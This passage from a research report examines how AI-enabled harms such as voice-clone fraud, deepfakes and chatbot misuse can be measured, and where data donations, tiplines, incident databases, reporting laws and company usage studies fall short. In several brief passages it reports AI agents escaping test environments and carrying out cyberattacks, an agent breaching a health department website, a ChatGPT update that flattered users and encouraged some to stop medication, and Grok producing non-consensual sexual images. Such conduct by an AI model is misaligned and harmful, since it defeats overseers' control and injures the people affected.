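| Garimella and colleagues | Colombia, Feb–Aug 2024 | 75 | 140 | 10% misinformation |
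| Liu and colleagues | India, Oct 2023–June 2024 | 3,500 | 5,953 | 20% of the items checked were misinformation |
| Nemani and Garimella | India, Apr–Sept 2024 | 3,127 | 4,818 | Political and violent content went viral more often than average |

There is much less evidence of this kind from the United States. *Designing and Testing a Mobile Application for Collecting WhatsApp Chat Data* (2024) describes a trial there in which 10 participants used an iPhone app to share limited parts of their chats.

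### What the Indian finding can't rule out

Garimella argues that anything that spreads widely on WhatsApp is likely to turn up in the sample. This is a good argument for political videos. If a video reached one group in 500, a random sample of 1,000 groups would have an 86% chance of including it, though the real chance would be different because Garimella's groups came from a few villages. The argument doesn't apply to fraud, because a scammer who imitates someone's son has no reason to want the message forwarded. Such a message would never get the label that brought items into the study, so the number of these messages could not have affected Garimella's count.

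Viral messages also made up only about 1% of the 5.5 million messages in Nemani and Garimella's data. In their tests, AI models were consistently better at labelling misleading claims, hate and other sensitive categories in viral messages than in the rest. A detector that seems to work on widely forwarded messages may therefore fail on ordinary conversation, so researchers can't assume it will be accurate on the other 99%.

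These studies leave out one-to-one chats. Liu and colleagues accepted only groups of more than five people, and Garimella and colleagues' tool filtered out groups with fewer than six members. A European project on WhatsApp in India and Brazil, led by Chauchard, chose not to ask for one-to-one conversations, to protect people's privacy, according to CORDIS's *Polarizing Chats?*. This is a sensible ethical choice, since the other person in the chat has not consented, but it excludes the conversations in which most frauds would take place.

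Even with one-to-one chats, the samples would be too small to measure a rare harm. If one WhatsApp user in 1,000 received a cloned voice message from a scammer during the study, a sample of 400 donors would usually include one such person or none. A sample of 3,127 would include about three. Researchers would need 16,000 donors to get around 16 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 50% either way.

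Donors also choose what to share. Liu and colleagues asked people for groups they felt comfortable sharing, which probably leaves out some of the worst ones. Nemani and Garimella traced a large volume of sexual videos to six of their 4,818 groups, so a few refusals could have changed the result a lot. In the small Indian sample, all 31 donors were Hindu men, although Muslims make up a significant part of the village's population. Hindu men may see little of the harassment that Muslims or women receive.

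The share of AI content in Indian WhatsApp groups has probably risen since the donations were collected, but measuring the increase would take another donation round. *Year in review*, by the Indian fact-checking site Alt News, describes 2025 as the year when Indian fact-checkers finally had to deal with AI content directly. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026), which tracks the corrections that users of X attach to misleading posts, finds that AI-made images and videos have risen steadily since 2023, with videos rising faster recently. Real pictures with false captions were still the most common type of misleading media.

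Garimella found no AI-written text, and suggests that tools for writing in Hindi may have been immature or that AI text is hard to recognise. The count is therefore much better evidence about pictures and videos than about text messages.

Instagram and some other services let users download their own message history, so researchers can study direct messages to young people. A teenager can donate a conversation and mark the parts that upset them. Researchers could find one-to-one abuse this way, but only if the teenager kept the messages and is willing to show them to an adult. If a girl's classmates pass around a deepfake of her, her donated messages would not reveal it, because the messages are on the classmates' phones.

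### Messages that people send to fact-checkers

A tipline is a number or account to which people forward suspicious messages, such as pictures or voice notes, and fact-checkers reply with an assessment. Meedan, a non-profit that works with fact-checkers, describes tiplines as a way to find misinformation on encrypted services that investigators often can't reach. If many people forward the same item, the fact-checkers learn that it is spreading, without needing access to anyone's chats.

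India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit ran a tipline during the 2024 election and shared its analyses with fact-checkers at 12 media organisations. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2024), the unit reports fewer deepfakes during the election and more videos with a synthetic audio track, along with many cheap fakes. Putting a false voice over real footage is easier than faking a face, and searching only for fake faces will miss it. The unit also reported voices made with tools from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, which then banned a series of users. The company needed the actual recordings to do this, so a survey or complaint total would not have been enough.

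Tiplines are poor at measuring how common something is. People forward messages that they doubt, so a convincing fake produces fewer tips than a clumsy one with the same audience. If each fake reaches 10,000 people, and 2% of those who see the clumsy one send it in but only 0.2% of those who see the convincing one do, the clumsy fake will produce 200 tips and the convincing one 20. The clumsy fake would look like the bigger problem, although the convincing one had probably deceived more people.

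The wording of a tipline's invitation also affects what people send. A tipline that asks for deepfakes will receive more AI content, and more real videos that people suspect are fake, than one that asks for rumours, so the AI shares of their tips can't be compared. People can't forward a phone call unless they recorded it.

### Reports of scam texts

In Britain and several other countries, phone customers can report a suspicious text or call to 7726, which spells SPAM on a keypad. For *An Overview of 7726 User Reports*, Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek (2025) obtained four months of British reports, from March to July 2024, from a major mobile operator. Of the 1,349,039 reports, 89% were about texts. The researchers sorted the 530,555 different texts using keywords, checks on the links and OpenAI's GPT-4o model. They classed 40% as scams and 35% as spam, or unwanted marketing. Their own labels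 for 384 random texts mostly matched the model's.

The most common scam in the reports was the "wrong number" text, a friendly message that seems meant for someone else and leads into a long conversation. Another familiar type is the "Hi Mum" text, in which a scammer pretends to be the recipient's child with a new phone. Many cloned-voice calls use the same story, but much of this fraud, including the "Hi Mum" text, works without AI.

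These reports show which texts get past the phone companies' filters, whereas previous research had mostly studied the texts that the filters blocked. But a rise in reports could mean that scammers sent more texts or that the filters got worse. The sample probably also leans towards Android users. During the study, the operator received one-tap reports from Google's messaging app but had not enabled Apple's version, so iPhone users had to forward a text themselves to report it.

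A larger limitation is that people who report a text have usually recognised the scam, so victims who believed the message are less likely to be among them. Each report contains the text that arrived, but any conversation after a reply, where a chatbot would be most useful to the scammer, may move to WhatsApp or Telegram.

Lu and Butler (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, collected screenshots that people had posted on the discussion site Reddit. The researchers explain that phone companies would have the most complete data, but privacy rules, encryption and regulation keep it largely out of reach. Reddit users often post suspicious conversations to ask for advice or warn others. The researchers extracted 175,430 exchanges, dated from June 2020 to December 2025, from four Reddit communities about scams. Unlike the 7726 reports, many include what the scammer wrote after the first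 message.

Scams that try to start a conversation made up half of the dataset and grew by about 100% a year, compared with 57% for scams that push a link. More than half of the exchanges (98,584) came from 2025. Lu and Butler note that this growth may mean that scams became more common or that people posted more of them. Data for 2020 began only in June, which makes growth from that year look faster than it was. Two of the four communities are for "scambaiters", who keep scammers talking for fun, so conversations are probably overrepresented. The users are mostly American and Canadian, and the researchers kept only text in English.

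Wrong-number scams were the most common type in the British reports, and also on Reddit from 2020 through 2024. Phone customers who tap a button and Reddit users who post screenshots are quite different groups, so this agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two lists that journalists compiled from the news.

Neither dataset can show how many of the scammers used AI, and it is often hard to tell whether a message is a scam at all. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,270 posts in which Reddit users had asked whether something was a scam. They classed 716 as scams, 118 as harmless and 436 (34%) as uncertain, because even experts couldn't decide without more information, such as the sender's address. The share of scams in that sample could therefore be anywhere from 56% to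 91%. A security company repeated the work on 59,991 of its own samples and also had to leave a third of them uncertain.

### Phone numbers that nobody uses

Researchers who study robocalls sometimes use a honeypot, which is a phone number, account or address set up to receive abusive contact. They use a large block of unused phone numbers, answer incoming calls automatically and record the audio. Nobody has a good reason to ring these numbers, so nearly every call is unsolicited or misdialled. Dividing the calls by the number of lines gives a rate that doesn't depend on people remembering or reporting calls. Researchers can also match recordings to count how many calls came from the same campaign.

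A honeypot works best for callers who dial widely and play everyone the same recording, but even then it needs many lines. The fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire went to between 5,000 and 25,000 numbers. If researchers had controlled one in every 10,000 numbers in the state and the caller had dialled at random, they could have expected between 0.5 and 2.5 calls. Political callers usually work from a list of voters, which wouldn't include unused numbers.

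Fake kidnapping calls are almost impossible to catch with a honeypot. The man who phoned Deborah Del Mastro needed a mother with a daughter, and an unused number isn't linked to a family or to a social media page with a child's voice on it. A caller who hears silence or a standard greeting will also hang up before the fraud begins. If a honeypot recorded no calls with a relative's cloned voice in a year, we would learn very little about how many families had received such calls.

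One of the few public figures for AI-generated calls comes from India. DiResta (2026), in *Democracy vs Deepfakes*, writes that more than 50 million such calls reportedly went out in two months of the 2024 election. This is compatible with Garimella's estimate that AI made up perhaps 1% of WhatsApp content during the same election, because donated WhatsApp groups contain no record of phone calls. The 50 million includes harmless calls as well as any that deceived people. DiResta describes some of the AI content as campaign outreach, in a country where parties have to reach voters in 22 languages, and someone who answers a recorded greeting in a candidate's cloned voice may know what it is.

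### Why software struggles to spot a cloned voice

The phone network makes it difficult to run an AI voice detector over a large sample of recorded calls. A traditional phone call carries sound only up to about 3,400 hertz, which removes the higher frequencies where a detector might find traces of synthesis. Mobile networks then compress speech by sending a compact description that the receiving phone uses to rebuild the voice, so even a real caller's voice arrives partly reconstructed by a machine. Background noise and dropped packets add more distortion. A detector trained on clean studio clips may treat any of this as a sign of AI, or may miss a cloned voice because the phone line has removed its flaws. Detectors may also struggle with newer voice generators, because they have learned the flaws of older ones.

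When a harm is rare, a detector's false alarms can outnumber its correct flags, just as false yes answers can outnumber true ones in a survey. If 1,000 of a million calls use a cloned voice, a detector that catches 95% of clones and wrongly flags 2% of human voices would flag 950 cloned calls and 19,980 human ones, so over 95% of its flags would be wrong. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for them and recover the true share of 0.1%. But if the analyst relies on a laboratory test in which the detector flagged only 1% of human voices, the corrected share would be 1.2%, nearly 12 times too high. The error rate has to be measured on real calls from the same network, which requires a large set of calls in which somebody already knows who was speaking.

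Even an accurate detector of synthetic voices would not measure AI-enabled harm. Companies use synthetic voices for appointment reminders and customer service, and some people who have lost their voices speak through a clone. Conversely, a criminal may read a chatbot's script in their own voice. The analyst needs to know what the caller said as well as whether the voice was synthetic. Software on the recipient's phone may eventually make this easier, but it would face the same false alarms.

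Companies that sell call blocking or voice detection publish figures based on their own customers, who may have bought the product because they were already receiving many fraudulent calls. If the number of "deepfake calls" doubles in a year, criminals may have made more of them, or the company may have signed a large bank or made its detector more sensitive. The figure is useful only if the company also publishes its definition of a deepfake call, its false-alarm rate on real calls, and the number of calls it checked, which readers need to work out the share flagged as deepfakes.

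### Harms that need an audience

Private channels may also matter less than people think. In *Online Safety Regulation & Private Online Communications*, a brief for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, Schwieter (2025) argues that terrorism, extremism, hate and disinformation "predominantly occur in public online spaces", mainly because propagandists want to reach as many people as possible. Schwieter accepts that extremists use private channels to recruit and plan, and that supporters of political parties in India and Brazil have spread disinformation on WhatsApp. But most of that activity seems to take place in large groups, which Schwieter regards as close to public.

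The argument about audiences doesn't depend on counts of known cases, which are open to observability bias. Schwieter acknowledges that poor access to data often leaves the role of private spaces unclear, but propaganda that reaches enough people to work, such as a phone campaign meant to swing a national election, is hard to keep secret.

The private share of misinformation depends on where one draws the line between public and private. Schwieter points out that a closed Telegram group can have more than 10,000 members, while a public post may have almost no readers. Under the definition used here, both a family chat and that Telegram group are private. The median group in Liu and colleagues' Indian sample had 104 members. Counting groups of more than 100 people as public would reclassify about half of the groups in that sample and lower the private share of misinformation, even though the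 messages would be the same.

Even a harm as personal as a sexual deepfake can happen in public. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examines public conversations in which people asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, to make images. An automated detector flagged 2,643 of 50,041 conversations, and reviewers confirmed 1,526 in which a user had explicitly asked for a non-consensual sexual image and Grok had produced one. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. The other 1,469 were 2.9% of all the conversations. Reviewers checked only flagged conversations, so these counts exclude any cases the detector missed. This abuse was visible without surveys or donated chats, but the study doesn't cover images that people made with other tools and sent to closed groups.

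Finding harmful content in private channels also doesn't establish how much harm it does. *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds* reports a field experiment before a presidential election in Brazil, in which people who cut back on WhatsApp saw fewer false rumours, but their beliefs and political polarisation changed little. Garimella has moved towards a similar view. The summary of an interview in *Misinformation on WhatsApp* (Garimella, 2026) reports the conclusion that such misinformation "may not be doing what everyone assumed".

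Fraudsters, by contrast, avoid an audience. If a man is pretending to have kidnapped someone's daughter, a neighbour or relative who overhears him might tell the mother to ring her daughter at work. The scam against Del Mastro worked partly by keeping the victim on the phone for five hours. Schwieter's brief does not cover fraud, but its reasoning implies that fraudsters will prefer private conversations. This is consistent with Gallup's finding that 73% of victims named a private channel as the main means of contact.

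## Incident databases and mandatory reports

An incident database is a public collection of reported cases of AI harm, which editors or software usually compile from news articles. Fraudsters avoid publicity, so these databases miss most of their activity. Some governments now require AI companies to report serious incidents, and researchers have proposed systems that would let the public report harms directly.

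### Three trackers

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide what becomes an entry. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". Editors need a specific event, an identifiable use of AI and at least one adequate public source. They also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without AI, which is a rough test of counterfactual harm for a single case. A near harm counts if something outside the system prevented the loss, as when a bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who used a cloned voice. Editors don't judge whether an allegation is true, so many entry titles include "reportedly" or "allegedly".

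The AI Incident Database gives each event one number, and editors attach later articles, lawsuits and official findings to it. In mid-November 2026 the newest number was 1828. This system limits duplicates, but it counts events of very different scale equally. Some entries cover a single family, while Incident 1824 covers a Taiwanese romance scam in which, according to prosecutors, a ring used voice cloning to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least $28 million.

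The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to track AI incidents in the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the software draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. OpenAI's language models sort AI-related events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. For each new event, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model checks whether any of them describes the same event. A model also uses three articles from different outlets to classify the type and severity of harm.

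The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards on December 5, 2026, up by roughly 30 a day since mid-November. But 11 of the 17 newest entries were hazards, including a speech by the head of MI6 and an investor's warning about human extinction. Two entries dated December 4 describe the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. One incident entry covers an 81-year-old Taiwanese man whose bank and local police stopped him from paying a romance scammer, while another covers AI-enabled fraud across Brazil, with estimated losses of up to R$57.8 billion a year.

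Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology run a tracker that uses language models to classify cases from the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). The classifications make patterns easier to find, but the tracker adds no new cases, so it can't independently confirm a trend in the database.

### From a phone call to Incident 1505

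Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists the 148 entries that editors added from May to July 2026. Incident 1505 is almost certainly Deborah Del Mastro's case, since its title describes scammers who cloned a daughter's voice to defraud a Bay Area mother in a fake kidnapping call, and its date is in May. A call like hers has to get through five steps to become an entry:

1. The victim realises that the call was a scam and suspects that the voice was a clone.
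2. Someone publishes the story. Bank files and FBI complaints aren't public, so a victim can report to both without giving the editors anything to work from.
3. The published account describes a specific case and attributes the voice to AI. If police announce that 40 families received such calls in a month but describe none of them, the editors' rules would normally keep all 40 out.
4. Someone submits the account to the database. According to *From Incidents to Insights*, this happens to only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report, and almost all of the submitted reports are in English.
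5. An editor confirms that the case is new and meets the definition.

Most cases are probably missing from the database because nobody publishes them. If a mother loses $5,400 and tells only her bank and her sister, her case will never appear there.

Editors classed 27 of the 148 new entries as scams or impersonation, which would be about 108 a year worldwide. Gallup's survey implied that around 1.8 million Americans lost money in 2025 to scams they thought involved AI. Even if that figure is 100 times too high, there would be 18,000 cases a year in the United States alone, and the database would hold fewer than 1% of them.

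Public chatbot scandals are much easier to record in an incident database. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's ChatGPT that flattered users, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. Users posted screenshots, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Victims of this kind of failure know they are using AI and which company made it, they have the evidence on their screens, and the company may confirm the problem. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the events most likely to enter a database include a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral and draws a company statement.

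Dozens of articles about such a scandal would normally become one entry in the AI Incident Database. They could become several in the OECD's monitor, because its software adds articles to an event for only four days and is likely to treat later ones as a separate event. Atherton and McGregor's rules usually exclude a false or offensive chatbot reply, even a widely publicized one, unless someone relied on it or came to harm.

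### Whose cases get in

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters supplied more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. Daniel Atherton alone supplied 23%. Another of the seven, AIAAIC, supplied 4% and runs its own public collection of AI incidents, so a case that appears in both collections may come from a single submission. Most of the systems in the entries came from American companies.

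Atherton's roundup shows how much one person's choices can affect the contents of an incident database. After noticing reports of AI-made videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 new entries came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, including 14 of the 25 entries on political influence. Atherton warns against treating the cluster as a measure of how often such harms occur. The search also suggests that the local press in other small countries has reported many cases that no database includes, even when the fakes were public.

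Entries are also more likely to name companies that victims can identify. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, found that OpenAI was linked to more of them than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's owner. OpenAI's products are very popular, and ChatGPT users know which company to name. Someone who hears a cloned voice on the phone doesn't know which company's software made it, and under the guide, editors should not guess.

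Incident databases rarely capture harms that build up slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* notes that a child's growing dependence on a chatbot seldom produces an event that a journalist can report. In all 1,331 of its cases involving children, the account came from a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform rather than from the child.

These studies are better evidence of the direction of the biases than of their size. None of them ran a direct test, which would start with an independent list of cases, such as a police force's files on voice-clone scams, and check how many appear in the databases.

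Incident databases are good for finding kinds of harm that nobody has thought to ask about. In early 2026, scammers sent AI-made pictures of missing dogs to two Florida families and asked them to pay vet bills. A survey designer wouldn't have known to ask about this, and a complaint might have been filed under a heading such as "impersonation". Two entries are enough to show that the scam exists and to warn other pet owners, but not to show how common it is.

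### Why yearly totals are not rates

Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, wrote that reports of AI incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. This describes the AI Incident Database accurately. To learn whether AI was becoming more dangerous, one would also need to know how many people were exposed to it and what share of the harms became entries:

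**harms per person exposed = entries ÷ (people exposed × share of harms that become entries)**

Neither number under the line is known, and the same 50% rise in entries fits very different trends:

| People exposed | Share of harms that become entries | Harms per person exposed |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | Up 50% |
| Doubles | No change | Down 25% |
| Doubles | Rises by half | Down 50% |
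| Rises by 20% | Halves | Up 150% |

Calculating a rate of harm from incident counts requires the number of people exposed, which is missing. For chatbot harms, researchers could use the number of people who talk to the chatbot. This doesn't work for voice fraud, because the scammer uses the software and the victim only answers the phone. The number of people with phones barely changes from year to year, so it can't explain much of a rise in cases. The number of scam calls that used a cloned voice would be a more useful denominator, but nobody has counted them.

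The OECD divides the number of AI incidents and hazards by the total number of AI news events, which partly corrects for changes in how much journalists write about AI. The OECD notes on its website that this share has fallen even though incidents and hazards are getting more press attention. But the share would also fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' stock prices, so, like a raw count, it doesn't measure risk.

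*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) attempts a fuller correction. It combines entries from the AI Incident Database with estimates of use, Google search trends as a measure of public attention, and a model of reporting delays. These delays can last years. In mid-2026, for example, editors added an entry dated January 2020 about a British man who lost £140,000 after seeing a deepfake advertisement. A chart by incident date will therefore show too few cases in recent years until editors catch up.

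These corrections work best when the missing cases resemble the recorded ones. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends calculating the range in which the true value could fall, given the unreported cases. This range widens as the unreported share grows. If more than 99% of cases are missing, as seems likely for voice fraud, it would be too wide to be useful.

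The growth in entries also depends on how much work the editors do. They added 108 entries from November 2025 to January 2026, according to an earlier roundup by Atherton, and 148 from May to July. At least 15 of the 40 extra entries came from the search of Kosovo's press.

### What companies have to report

Databases that rely on the news get little information from the companies involved. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues, 2025) studied 202 privacy and ethical incidents from AIAAIC's collection and found too little reporting by AI developers and users. Two laws now require some of this reporting.

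The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report these incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days and sooner after a death. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 is therefore unlikely to produce many reports before December 2027.

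Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required companies whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. According to an entry from December 4, 2026 in the OECD's monitor, the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

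California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers injury caused by loss of control of a model, a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

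A fake kidnapping call would almost certainly fall under neither law. Voice-cloning tools are not on the EU's high-risk list, and the companies that make them would seldom learn that a customer had used one to defraud a family. In California, losses from a single incident would have to reach $1 billion, about 185,000 times what Del Mastro lost. The state's definition of catastrophic risk includes extortion by a model only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and the man who phoned Del Mastro was directing the scam himself.

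Australia's prime minister has announced an AI regulator that will require companies to report incidents rapidly, according to a November 2026 entry in the OECD's monitor. The announcement followed an OpenAI agent's breach of a health department website, so the reporting requirement may also focus on what AI systems do rather than on what criminals do with them.

### Letting the public report

Dai and colleagues propose that people affected by an AI system should be able to report problems directly. Someone would collect the reports, look for patterns and act on them. The proposal draws on systems such as the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two US health agencies run, and the confidential system through which American pilots and other aviation workers report safety problems. As of June 2025, Dai and colleagues knew of no such public system in mainstream use for AI.

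VAERS shows why the second step, looking for patterns, matters. Doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in people who had received COVID-19 vaccines. Researchers then looked across the VAERS reports and found that the higher risk appeared to be limited to younger men. By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the company it is about, which must respond, but Dai and colleagues found no sign that the bureau had acted on patterns across its complaints.

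Direct reports could also reveal harms that don't spread well on social media. Around the time of the flattering ChatGPT update, Reddit users described relatives who had developed severe delusions while talking to the chatbot. Those accounts led to magazine stories, but Dai and colleagues found no public response from OpenAI comparable to its withdrawal of the update.

Incident reports again lack a denominator, so, as with fraud complaints, a rise could mean more harm or more reporting. VAERS reports have the same problem, but health agencies know roughly how many people received each vaccine and how often myocarditis occurs without vaccination, so they can compare the reports with the number they would expect. For cloned-voice calls, nobody knows the number of calls or the normal number of reports.

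Dai and colleagues leave open how to handle unequal reporting. They suggest that whoever runs the system could accept the reports as they are, assume that different groups report at broadly similar rates, or check some reports against other information. Assuming similar rates is risky for fraud, because shame keeps some victims from reporting it.

Their design also ties each report to a known AI system, so that its operator can fix the problem. Someone who hears a cloned voice can't name the system that produced it, so a reporting scheme for fraud victims would have to organise reports by details they do know, such as the caller's story, the number on the screen and how they paid.

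Reports organised like this could still reveal changes in scammers' methods. If the share of reported fake kidnapping calls that demand payment in cryptocurrency rose from 5% to 40% in a month, a change in the total number of reports wouldn't explain the rise. Police could warn the public about the new method without knowing how many families had received the calls.

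## What AI companies and platforms can see

Companies hold records that victims and journalists lack. An AI company can see what a scammer asks its model to make, and a platform can see some of what reaches the intended victims. But each company holds only part of the story. If the voice that Deborah Del Mastro heard was a clone, the evidence of the crime was scattered like this:

| Step | Who could have a record | What the record would lack |
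|---|---|---|
| Someone clones the daughter's voice | The voice-cloning company, if the scammer used an online service | Whom the scammer called |
| The scammer phones the mother | The phone company | What the caller said |
| The mother wires the money | The transfer company | Why she sent it |

Nobody routinely matches these records, so an investigator would usually need the victim to connect them.

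Anyone with a suitable computer can download a voice or image model and run it at home, and then no company sees what they make. ElevenLabs could ban the users behind some of the fake audio in India's 2024 election because they had used its service, but it could have done nothing about audio made with a downloaded model.

Encryption also limits what platforms can see. WhatsApp can't read the messages it carries, but it knows which accounts exist, how they behave and which ones people complain about. When a user reports a chat, WhatsApp receives the latest messages from it. If a scammer runs a model on their own computer and sends the results over WhatsApp, the only readable evidence is on their own devices and the victim's phone, unless the victim reports the chat.

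### What gets a case into a misuse report

OpenAI regularly publishes reports on people it has caught misusing ChatGPT. One report, *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate police. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. Each company could see something the other could not, and the case might never have been discovered without the lead.

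OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that its investigators focus on patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions". This is sensible because a single request may look innocent. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes a golf-themed opening message from a "pig butchering" network, which befriends people online and then steers them into fake investments. But a focus on patterns is better suited to finding large networks, and a scammer who uses ChatGPT to write to a single victim may produce no pattern to find.

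Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described a Telegram bot that helped people run romance scams and had more than 10,000 monthly users. The bot's operator advertised Anthropic's model, Claude, as having high emotional intelligence. The number of users doesn't show how many people were defrauded, because some users may have defrauded several people and others nobody. Anthropic could not observe what happened after users copied a message into another app.

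The number of published cases depends on how many investigators a company employs, which leads they receive and what the company chooses to publish. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, and no scam networks. That does not mean scammers had stopped using ChatGPT since July. An increase in cases would also be hard to interpret, because either better detection or more crime can lead to more bans and arrests.

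Adding up cases from several companies could also count the same gang more than once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that these groups may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

Even in a confirmed case of misuse, it may be hard to tell how much harm AI added. The Russian campaign set up a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the centre's published material appeared to be original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but the centre could have published most of its work without it.

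Conversations about scams can come from people trying to avoid them as well as from scammers. In the October 2025 report, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them. At the upper end of that estimate, 300 of every 400 scam-related conversations would come from people checking for scams, and a keyword search that counted all 400 as misuse would report four times the actual number.

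### Usage studies remove much of the misuse

AI companies also publish studies of how people use their products, based on very large samples. Google's first such report drew on 15 million conversations in more than 150 countries, according to *What Google's new AI study tells us* (Nordqvist, 2026). OpenAI's public dataset about ChatGPT covers July 2024 to September 2026. With samples this large, researchers could in principle calculate what share of conversations are used for fraud or produce abuse.

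The companies designed these studies for a different purpose and often exclude the people who matter most for measuring harm. OpenAI's 2025 study left out deleted and banned accounts, users under 18, people who were not logged in and anyone who had opted out of having their chats used for training, according to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*. The study would therefore miss a scammer whom OpenAI had banned, a scammer who had opted out of training and a 15-year-old who asked for a fake picture of a classmate. It also left out requests that other companies' software sends to OpenAI's models, and a scam centre that automates its messages would probably use that route.

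For *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 249,834 conversations with Claude, Anthropic first removed conversations that broke its usage policies. These were fewer than 5% of the total, or at most about 13,000. Removing them matters little for a study of how people work with AI, but it makes the dataset nearly useless for estimating misuse. The 5% is an upper limit on the share of conversations Anthropic removed, not an estimate of harm, because a conversation can break a company's policy without hurting anyone.

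Other studies narrow the sample by subject. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) kept Claude conversations that matched tasks from a list of occupations, and only 23% of those were unrelated to work. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that recent reports by two AI companies never mention erotic or pornographic content, although people clearly use chatbots to write it. Readers could easily assume that a category missing from such reports doesn't exist.

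The AI Observatory tries to provide an outside check. Its researchers, from Stanford, MIT and other institutions, combined seven existing datasets of conversations that people had agreed to share. The combined data covers 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 users and 52 models from 2023 to 2025. Anka Reuel, who co-leads the project, said of the companies' data, "There is no independent source to corroborate it" (Guo, *We still don't know how people are really using AI*).

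Researchers who have the raw conversations can apply a company's exclusion rules and measure what the rules remove. Even rules that remove few conversations overall can greatly reduce the measured rate of abuse. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1% of the 24,521 conversations, or 245, contain harassment, and that a filter removes 80% of those but only 4% of the whole sample. About 49 harassing conversations would remain among 23,540, or 0.2%, so someone who saw only the filtered data would underestimate the rate of harassment by a factor of about five. The actual reduction depends on how well a company's filter finds each type of abuse.

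The Observatory's sample is biased too, because people planning a fraud seldom agree to share their chats with researchers. WildChat, a similar public dataset, came from free chatbots whose users had to consent twice before starting. *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests those users were more technically skilled than average.

A bigger sample doesn't remove this bias. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 Americans shared a year of their ChatGPT conversations, and the published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations. If one in 5,000 ChatGPT users were a fraudster, and fraudsters were as likely to join as everyone else, the adults would include about 13 fraudsters. If fraudsters were a tenth as likely to join, there would be about one. The panel is a good source on how often people ask about their health, the subject of one in ten conversations, but a poor source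 on crime.

Another option is to let outsiders direct research on a company's data. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a project in which independent researchers did this with Anthropic. The company kept the raw data, ran the analyses on its own computers and reviewed every result before releasing it. The researchers could choose the questions, but Anthropic decided which conversations to include.

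### Views, bans and advertising revenue

Social media platforms have a measure that avoids some of these problems. Meta publishes the prevalence of several kinds of banned content on Facebook and Instagram:

**prevalence = estimated views of violating content ÷ estimated views of all content**

Meta estimates how often people see content that breaks its rules by having reviewers check a random sample of views. This is much better than counting removals because it doesn't depend on users reporting a post or software catching it. But reviewers may not recognise a convincing deepfake, and the estimate gives every view the same weight, whether someone scrolled past a fake advertisement or lost their savings to it.

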